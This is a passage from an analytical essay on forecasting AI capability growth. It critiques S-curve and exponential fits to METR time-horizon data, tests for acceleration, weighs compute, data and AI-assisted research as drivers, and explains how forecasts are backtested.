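An imprecise measurement of one model also distorts the doubling time less when the models compared are years apart, because the error is spread over many doublings. Cotra gave the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, a twelvefold range. GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 are nearly three years apart, and the doubling time calculated from those two alone is 138 days with the central estimate of 12 hours, 163 days with the lower limit and 104 days with the upper. The same uncertainty would have a much larger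 effect on an estimate of the pace over the past six months that relied on Opus 4.6.

If METR's fastest people did its hardest tasks, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test for, the slope would change. For example, if measured task lengths rose only as the 0.9th power of true lengths, every slope on the chart would be 10% too shallow, and a measured doubling time of 131 days would mean a true one of 118 days.

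### The S-curve of Ge, Bastani and Bastani

All of these estimates assume that the straight line is the right shape. In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani, at the University of Pennsylvania, fitted a logistic curve to the TH1 horizons of METR's 15 frontier models. METR had dismissed this shape in an appendix to its first paper because its fit put the midpoint far in the future. Ge and colleagues objected, reasonably, that METR gave no numbers to support this. Their own fit put the midpoint on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They interpret the progress since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, as the nearly straight middle of an S-curve.

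By their measure, the S-curve was far more accurate, with a mean squared error of 27 square minutes compared with 340 for METR's exponential. That corresponds to a typical miss of about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential. But they fitted the S-curve to minimise squared error in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to minimise squared error in the logarithm of the horizon. Scoring both in minutes therefore gives the S-curve a large advantage.

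Using squared error in minutes also gives the older models almost no weight in the fit. A 20% miss on GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at 173 minutes, adds about 1,200 to the total, while the same percentage miss on GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes, adds about 1. Comparing TH1 horizons with a rough stand-in for the published curve shows how this affects a fit. The stand-in is a logistic with a ceiling of 200 minutes, a midpoint on 6 June 2025 and an initial growth rate of 1% a day.

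| Model | Measured horizon | Logistic | Squared error in minutes | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 min | 3.5 seconds | 29 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 4.0 min | 27 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 53 min | 9 | 0.1 |
| o3 | 94 min | 75 min | 360 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 130 min | 63 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 173 min | 168 min | 25 | 0.04 |

The curve puts GPT-4's horizon at about a ninetieth of its measured value, but when error is scored in minutes, this miss counts less than half as much as missing GPT-5 by 6%. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 error would dominate the others in the table. A curve can therefore score very well in minutes while failing to describe most of the history that led people to believe in an exponential.

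There is a case for weighting recent models more heavily, because planners care more about hours than seconds and models from 2019 may have little bearing on current methods. The same reasoning supports starting METR's regression in 2024. But squared error in minutes gives the most weight to the models with the largest errors in minutes. METR's interval on TH1 is about 8 minutes wide for GPT-4 and 330 minutes wide for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. As ratios, the two intervals are similar, each extending about a factor of two either side of the estimate. When errors are proportional in this way, fitting the logarithms is the standard choice.

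Ge and colleagues concede part of this. They call the comparison "not fair" because the curves minimise different errors, and note that all the scores come from the data used for fitting. They did not fit both curves on the same scale, but the result would probably have been close. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, horizons grew from 56 to 173 minutes in 268 days. A straight line through those endpoints gives 128 minutes for GPT-5, and an exponential that doubles every 165 days gives 112. The measured value was 138, so the straight line is closer, but both estimates are well inside METR's interval for GPT-5, which ran from 68 to 281 minutes.

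### Base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues did not rest their case on the single S-curve. Since data alone can't settle the shape, they also proposed a reason to expect a plateau. In their account, base models improved exponentially before 2023 as developers added data and made the models larger, and then levelled off because further scaling cost too much. Growth carried on because developers then trained models to reason, which means working through intermediate steps before answering. Their formula is

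h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R),

where B is base ability, R is reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. R is zero for models without reasoning training. The two abilities multiply because reasoning is of little use to a weak base model and greatly improves a strong one.

They tried several shapes for B and R. With S-curves for both, base ability reached its midpoint on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to reach its midpoint on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. On this view, the exponential would continue only with another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave it to others to judge how likely that is.

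They also proved that if overall capability is the product of k technologies whose S-curves are equally steep and have evenly spaced midpoints, its growth rate falls in k roughly equal steps. Before the first midpoint, each technology adds its full growth rate, so capability grows k times as fast as a single technology would. As each technology passes its midpoint, its contribution fades and the overall rate drops by one step, until growth stops after the last midpoint. With k = 2, the rate halves at the first midpoint and falls to zero after the second.

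The theorem shows how a series of technologies can sustain growth and then run out, but it fits 2025 poorly. Base ability supposedly passed its midpoint in November 2024, so growth should have slowed, yet METR's doubling times are shorter for windows that start later. The version fitted to data avoids this problem by giving reasoning its own steepness and including it only from September 2024. Those additions are plausible, but they let the formula fit an acceleration that the theorem alone would not predict.

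Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 204 when both abilities follow S-curves and 2,875 when both follow exponentials, and took this as support for S-curves. The second number should raise doubts about the comparison. If γ₂ is close to zero, the exponential version becomes METR's own curve, which scored 340, so it could have scored about that or better if they had fitted it to minimize squared error in minutes. They fitted it to passes and failures on individual tasks instead, but scored it by squared error in minutes. The 2,875 is partly a result of that mismatch, so it can't show that exponential growth is eight times worse as a description.

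### Testing the ceiling

METR objects to logistic curves in general because early data barely constrain the ceiling. That is a good reason to distrust any estimate of a distant ceiling, but it doesn't fully address the claim by Ge and colleagues that the curve had passed its midpoint and that part of its right side was already visible in the data. Results from the next few models would test that claim.

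A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. Ge and colleagues don't state that height, but their results allow a fairly close estimate. With 15 models and a mean squared error of 27.4, the squared errors add up to 411, so the curve must be within about 20 minutes of every model's horizon. On TH1, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 in July. At the midpoint in early June, the curve must therefore have been between 74 and 129 minutes, and most likely near 100. That puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes, and no more than 260.

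In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR published a TH1 horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, already above the 200-minute ceiling. The latest of the 15 models in the fit is GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which came out the same month as Opus 4.5. The horizon had risen by only 25% in the 104 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which is largely why growth in 2025 looked like an S-curve starting to level off. Opus 4.5 ended this slowdown almost immediately. However, its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so that result alone could not rule out a 200-minute ceiling.

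Claude Opus 4.6 came much closer to doing so in February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours, more than three times the likely ceiling. The two figures come from different task suites, since METR measured Opus 4.6 on TH1.1, where recent models tend to score higher. GPT-5's horizon rose the most under the new suite, by 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives 310 minutes, just below the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, which is 318 minutes. Even without the public tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well, its horizon was over seven hours. By May METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a limit that would not have mattered if models had levelled off at three or four hours.

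The two-part model is harder to test because its ceiling was higher. Its curve was still close to METR's line in early July 2026, by which time a seven-month doubling time takes GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes to a little over six hours. Reasoning would then be just past its midpoint, so if base ability had nearly levelled off, the final ceiling would be about twice that, or roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.6 reached that level four months before the supposed midpoint, so this version also seems to have been too low. METR's seven-month line, starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, also did badly, predicting less than seven hours for February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12.

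These results refute the S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025 and count heavily against the two-part fit, but they don't refute the reasoning behind either curve. A method of improving models can still stop producing gains, and Ge and colleagues said they were offering an alternative to the exponential, not a firm forecast. One could fit a new logistic to the longer horizons, with a later midpoint and a higher ceiling, and it would be hard to rule out with the existing data.

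*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to TH1.1 data, using a single statistical model that estimates the horizons and the trend together instead of in METR's two steps. All four curves predict results left out of the fitting about equally well, but their forecasts diverge sharply. The left-out results come from the same period as the rest, so they test only how well each curve describes the past.

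On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls by the fraction of the ceiling already reached, so at a fifth of the ceiling, growth is a fifth slower than at the start. A slowdown of that size could escape notice in METR's data. For models since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161 days, so the true growth rate could be almost a fifth below the estimate. If the best model has a 12-hour horizon, the ceiling could therefore be about 60 hours, two or three doublings away, without the slowdown being noticeable.

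## Whether the pace has stayed constant, and what sets it

Measurement error that can hide a slowdown can also hide a speed-up, or make steady progress look like one. To test for a change of pace, researchers fit the data twice. They start with a straight line, y = a + b · t, where t is the date and y is a measure that rises steadily when the pace is constant, such as the logarithm of the time horizon. Then they let the line bend at some date t*:

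y = a + b · t + c · max(0, t − t*).

The slope is b before t* and b + c after it. The bent line is more flexible than the straight one, so it always fits at least as well. A closer fit is evidence of a bend only if the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

One common yardstick is the Bayesian information criterion, a score that adds a penalty for complexity to a penalty for error:

n · ln(S/n) + k · ln n.

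n is the number of models, S is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of fitted parameters. A lower score is better. A bend adds two parameters, c and t*. With 15 models, this raises the penalty by 5.4, so the bend has to cut S by at least 30% to lower the score. With 40 models, a cut of 17% is enough. Even this rule can be too lenient, because the researcher chooses t* after seeing the data.

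A harder test is to fit each curve to only the earlier models and check which curve best predicts the later models' scores.

### Epoch AI's four measures

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI applied a test of this kind to four measures of progress: its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon on TH1.1, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It tried eight curves, from a straight line to one that becomes vertical at a finite date. For each measure, it fitted the curves to the first few models and scored them mainly on the models from the following six months. It then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process until the data ran out.

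Progress sped up on three of the measures. Across those three, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did well on individual measures, so the study is good evidence that the pace increased, but it doesn't establish by how much or whether the pace is still rising.

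WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outcomes, such as code that passes its tests, and is easiest to use when a program can check the answer. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can often do this. If this explanation is right, the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, which may be too little to show an acceleration.

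In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's horizon 40% faster in October 2024. A 40% faster rate shortens a seven-month doubling time to five months. The dates are rough. April is five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for o1-mini's score runs from 133 to 138, which covers more than four months of progress at the later pace.

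### Why the ECI rises in a straight line

The ECI combines 37 benchmarks into one score, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. It uses item-response theory, the method from educational testing that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. In the version that Epoch AI sets out for its mathematics index, the probability p that a model answers a question correctly follows

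ln(p/(1 − p)) = a · (θ − b),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best reproduce the record of right and wrong answers. Because the method estimates difficulty along with ability, it can compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap.

A doubling time for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meaningless because the scale has no natural unit or zero. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take almost 11 years to go from GPT-5's 150 to 300. If Epoch AI had set the two models at 30 and 50 instead, the frontier would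 reach double GPT-5's score in about three and a half years, with the same test results.

A steady rise in the ECI still implies exponential growth in the odds of answering a given question correctly, because each extra point of ability in the formula multiplies those odds by the same factor. METR's α works the same way, and the logarithm of the horizon rises with it. A straight ECI line therefore corresponds to a constant doubling time on METR's chart, and a bend to a change in the doubling time. Agreement between the two measures is only partial confirmation, though, because developers train their models for the kinds of task that both measures use.

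### Two companies, two breaks

A trend line through the best models from all companies can hide what happened at each one. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately. OpenAI's ECI scores began to climb about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. OpenAI then held most of the records for a while, so the industry's frontier sped up too. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster to begin with, and it caught up and took the lead. The two companies each sped up once, more than a year apart, so the frontier's pace did not quadruple.

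For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup in Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

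The estimate depends on where the analyst puts the bend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, reports two of Anthropic's fits from April 2026. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the bend one Opus release later, at Opus 4.6. The higher figure depends heavily on one model, since Mythos Preview scored about eight points above Opus 4.6 only two months later.

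A one-off jump of eight points puts a company about six months ahead of its old trend and keeps it there, whereas raising the slope from 15 to 29 points a year widens the lead by 14 points every year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models on METR's chart rule out a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well.

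| Analysis | Later slope divided by earlier slope |
|---|---|
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic, bend at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic, bend at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos plus bend | 1.63 |

Every analysis in the table finds some acceleration. The lower figure for all developers may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't investigate much further, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

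### The fall in pretraining loss

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Pretraining loss, also reported as log-perplexity, measures how badly the model then predicts text it has never seen. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the piece of text that came next. A model that always assigned the right piece a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. At 60%, the loss would be 0.51.

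In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two joined lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the right continuation rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% after it. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

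Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 but predicted text hardly any better, and that steady improvement began only with GPT-5.3. The flat period fits Ge and colleagues' view that progress in base models had levelled off, but the improvement in 2026 does not fit a permanent ceiling. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's data as confirmation that pretraining still yields gains.

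Part of the contrast could come from the measurement. OpenAI's sample of unseen text is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o the company changed how its models divide text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, it could have hidden some improvement in 2024. The change would not explain why loss fell so quickly two years later. Mowshowitz thinks the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact, but doubts it.

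Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap is about a year and a half of progress at the recent frontier pace, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index changed slope at that time.

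On 5 December three METR researchers offered a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict the next piece of text and in how much they gain from writing many pieces before settling on an answer. Benchmarks that allow long answers reward both abilities. If OpenAI's models gained mostly from longer answers in 2024 and 2025 and mostly from better prediction in 2026, their scores could rise steadily throughout. METR published this as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

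Anthropic had published its own loss curve a day earlier, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in response to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree not to push loss below certain limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, according to METR, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies measured loss on different text, so the two curves are not directly comparable.

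### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

There are three main candidates for the cause: faster research with help from AI, more computing power, and delayed improvements that arrived together.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for the delay. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and also use computing power it had been unable to exploit. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for one or more larger training runs. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, not an established fact.

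If the recent drop in OpenAI's loss is a backlog of progress from the delay, the company's long-run pace is closer to its average over the whole period. At METR's fitted rates, its loss fell by about 0.19 in the four years to November 2026, or nearly 0.05 a year. The decline should return to about that pace once the backlog is gone. Anthropic's smoother curve fits this account, because a company that never stalled would have no backlog.

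Steady growth in computing power can't explain the break unless there was such a backlog. Loss typically falls as a power law in computing power, so each doubling reduces loss by less than the one before. To make loss fall seven times as fast, a developer would need more than seven doublings in the time that one used to take.

AI assistance could be part of the cause, since OpenAI's researchers, like Anthropic's, use their own models. But Pachocki expects a burst of AI-assisted breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027, which suggests he thinks the largest effect is still to come. Another year of loss data would help, because a slope that stayed near 0.156 would be hard to attribute to a backlog from 2024 and 2025.

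### Computing power

Computing power has grown more regularly than any other force behind AI progress. O'Neill and colleagues reported that the computing power used in frontier training runs doubled every five to six months. At that rate, it grows four- to fivefold every year and at least a thousandfold over five years.

Cheaper chips can supply only part of this growth. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two years, spending on the largest training runs would still have to grow almost threefold a year, or about 180-fold in five years. Developers can put off the problem by training for longer or by giving one model a larger share of the chips they already own, but both options have limits. In a sceptical essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) cites the need for exponentially growing resources as one argument against runaway progress. Moore reached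 a similar conclusion about chip factories.

The effect of slower growth in computing power depends on how much of AI's progress comes from it. If algorithms account for 46% of the growth in METR's horizon, as one estimate suggests, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to 15 months once computing power stopped growing. *My picture of the present in AI* gives algorithms a larger share, perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress overall, which would lengthen the doubling time only to between 9 and 12 months.

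Both calculations assume that algorithms keep improving at the same pace, which is unlikely. The table uses the 46% estimate and compares that case with the opposite extreme, in which algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion as growth in computing power.

| Growth rate of computing power | Horizon doubling time, algorithms unaffected | Horizon doubling time, algorithms slow equally |
|---|---|---|
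| Unchanged | 7 months | 7 months |
| Half | 9.6 months | 14 months |
| A quarter | 11.8 months | 28 months |
| Zero | 15 months | No growth |

Going from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes almost four doublings. That is a little over two years at seven months per doubling, three years at 9.6 months and nearly four and a half at 14. A moderate slowdown in the growth of computing power could therefore delay this milestone by ten months to more than two years, depending on how much algorithmic progress slows with it.

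### Better algorithms

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a new method needs to match an old result. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, pairing old recipes with new text and new recipes with old text, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

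Better text cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. These gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. At that rate, efficiency doubled every 13 months.

These figures may not carry over to frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so it gains more from carefully selected text than a large one, which can absorb a mixture of good and bad. The small runs also do not capture what Patel and Han consider the main value of better recipes, letting developers train much larger models without the process breaking down. If progress does depend mainly on text, it could stall when developers run out. The internet is not growing fast enough to meet demand, and repeatedly filtering the same text has limited benefit. Developers also train on text written by models, but Patel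 and Han did not test how well that works. They have no particular reason to expect a stall, though.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that the effects of algorithms and computing power are hard to separate because some methods help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025, and another with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and better methods in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the old methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had used the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the old methods might have matched the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain. The rest of the measured gain appeared only because the training run was larger.

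Davidson thinks this bias is small if companies recalculate their efficiency every few months, as he guesses they do. On his example numbers, about three-quarters of algorithmic progress, counted in doublings, would remain if training runs stopped growing. That would put the outcome closer to the table's middle column than to its right-hand one, though this doesn't account for the computing power that experiments need.

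The current rate is also disputed. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold efficiency gains each year inside AI companies, far above Patel and Han's estimate of 1.9-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude. Companies could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing how their current methods perform on last year's computing budget.

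### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Reinforcement learning is the leading explanation for the 2024 acceleration. Kaplan says scaling it up produced large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. Epoch AI is more cautious about the cause, because developers expanded reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning, and used more computing power on each answer, all within a few months.

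Scaling up a new kind of training can raise the pace only for a limited time. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a developer's training budget, and spending on it doubles every two months while the total budget doubles every six. After about 17 months it takes half the budget, and from then on it can't grow much faster than the budget. Growth from this source then drops to about a third of its earlier rate, even if the method works as well as ever.

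This gives some support to nostalgebraist's lab-by-lab reading. If Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI, each company would have sped up once, as their scores suggest, and the same cause would explain Anthropic's break in 2025. But this reading doesn't easily explain why neither company's pace visibly fell back afterwards. OpenAI's may have held up because pretraining began to improve again just as the gains from reinforcement learning were becoming harder to get. Reinforcement learning also needs tasks that a program can grade, and developers can write these more easily for programming than for management or scholarship.

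A developer can often improve a score by letting the model work longer, or by having it make several attempts and keep the best, but both cost more. If each doubling of the horizon required a fourfold increase in spending, the trend would soon become too expensive. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that such increases in spending do not explain most recent gains. A comment on it suggests checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the horizon does.

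The check works because paying a person to do a task that is twice as long costs twice as much. If horizons and running costs both double every four months, the cost of AI relative to human labour stays the same. If running costs double every three months instead, they grow 16-fold in a year while horizons grow eightfold, so the relative cost of AI doubles. At that rate, a model that starts at a tenth of the human cost would match it in a little over three years. Cheaper chips and more efficient models would postpone that date.

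### AI that speeds up AI research

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation of how the break began could still be right.

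The 80% figure would have surprised many observers a few months earlier. In spring 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of a research team's work, experiments also need computing power, and algorithms are only one source of progress.

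Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's division of the credit. Tadepalli, who also wrote *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a formula in which

progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labour includes the work of both people and AI, and research compute is the computing power used for experiments, not for the final training run. Labour alone would have to grow 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. But a company whose researchers start producing more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. If labour and research compute both double, the rate of progress doubles too, and labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. After allowing for this extra computing power, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

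The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit, since the company might not have bought the extra computing power without AI's help. The answer still matters for whether the acceleration can last, because better models can supply more labour at little extra cost, but more experiments require more chips. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though its details on bottlenecks are redacted. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers at Anthropic described early signs that it soon might.

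### Whether anything holds the rate fixed

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* starts from a standard equation in the economics of growth, which gives one answer. Let A be the level of AI technology and R the amount of research effort. The growth rate of A is

g = δ · R^λ / A^β.

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β is positive, because ideas get harder to find. If research effort stays the same, growth slows as A^β rises. If research effort grows exponentially, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of R. For example, if λ/β is one half and research effort doubles every six months, A eventually doubles every twelve months. If A grows faster than its long-run rate, the denominator grows faster than the numerator, and progress slows until the two grow at the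 same rate again.

Exponential growth in research effort can therefore keep a doubling time steady. This may be why the line on METR's chart stayed fairly straight during a long period of exponential growth in computing power and spending. But the doubling time stays constant only while the inputs keep growing at the same rate. If their growth rate halves, the doubling time of A eventually doubles.

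AI that does its own research could replace this mechanism, because R would then rise with A even if the numbers of chips and people stayed the same. The growth rate would depend on the return on research, which is the number of times research capacity doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. The growth rate would rise if the return were above 1, fall if it were below 1, and stay constant only if it were exactly 1.

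Tadepalli estimates two such returns and argues that the smaller one decides the outcome. The return on capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do, is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency, meaning how much research AI does with a given amount of computing power, is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The model does not require the efficiency return to be near 1, and progress became self-accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Much of the uncertainty comes from the disputed rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for that rate became self-accelerating, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Naam, writing before METR published its findings about Anthropic, thinks the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

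The records of individual companies suggest that progress has stayed steady largely because one source of improvement has taken over from another. OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet its ECI scores rose faster as it expanded reinforcement learning. When pretraining improved sharply in 2026, the ECI trend did not speed up again. This may be because the gains from reinforcement learning were shrinking by then, or because the ECI responds only weakly to pretraining loss. Developers move money and staff to whichever method currently gives the largest improvement for its cost, which would help keep the overall trend steady.

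Such replacements can keep a line fairly straight for years, but they don't determine its slope, and the pace did change at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in 2025. The sources are also less independent than the theorem by Ge and colleagues assumes. Larger pretraining runs, more reinforcement learning, longer answers and more experiments all use computing power, so a slowdown in its growth would weaken all of them at about the same time.

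## How trend forecasts are tested, and how recent ones fared

Nothing guarantees that the pace will hold, so the case for extrapolating it depends on how well such forecasts have worked. The surest test is to wait and compare the forecast with what happens, but this is slow. A quicker test is a backtest, in which a researcher makes a forecast from an earlier date, using only the data available then, and compares it with what happened next.

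### Running a backtest

To test a forecast from a past date, a researcher discards everything measured later and chooses a forecasting rule before looking at the outcome. Suppose the date is March 2025, when METR published its first paper on task length, and the rule is that the best horizon so far keeps doubling at the fitted rate. METR's doubling time was seven months, and the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 56 minutes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max came out 268 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its forecast horizon is 134 minutes. METR measured 173 minutes, which means the forecast was 0.4 doublings too low.

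The researcher then moves the date forward and repeats the exercise until the data run out, as Epoch AI did with its four measures. The errors show how far the method usually misses and whether it tends to forecast too high or too low. They also show whether its intervals are the right width. If only half the outcomes fall inside the 80% intervals, the intervals are too narrow, however good the central forecasts are.

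One forecast is weak evidence for a growth rate, because the rate that fits better depends on which model is scored. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as GPT-5.1 Codex Max and had a horizon of 289 minutes, which is 1.1 doublings above the forecast. A four-month doubling time would have given a forecast of about 260 minutes, which is slightly too low for Claude Opus 4.5 but much too high for GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

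A backtest can also mistakenly use information that wasn't available when the forecast would have been made. For example, nobody had GPT-5's remeasured horizon of 214 minutes before January 2026, so a forecast "made" in 2025 could not have used it. Choosing the four-month rate because progress in 2025 turned out to be fast is a less obvious form of the same mistake.

A high R² cannot replace this test. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted line accounts for, and the fitting procedure maximizes that share. A curve can fit past data closely and then immediately fail to predict new data, as the S-curve with a midpoint in June 2025 did.

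Very different processes can also produce the same R². METR's horizons grew by about twelve doublings in seven years, and the line fitted to them had an R² of 0.98. Steady growth with independent errors of about half a doubling would give that figure. A random walk that gains 1.7 doublings a year, give or take 0.7, would also give it on average, even though it has no underlying line and carries each year's deviation into all later years. Steady growth would nearly always stay within a factor of two of its line, whereas the random walk can drift any distance from the line fitted to it.

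### Technology as a random walk

The second process is a random walk with drift. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used it to work out how far an extrapolated trend is likely to miss. Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost or performance. Then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. To forecast τ years ahead, they start from the latest value and add τ times the average change over the past m years. The variance of the error is

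K² · (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from the τ new shocks, each of which adds K² to the variance. The second comes from error in the estimate of μ. The average of m shocks has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ and so the variance by τ². The two terms are equal when τ = m, which means the forecast covers as many years as the data.

The table applies the formula to the example above, with K set to 0.7 doublings a year. The outcome should fall within the listed factor of the forecast, above or below, about 95% of the time.

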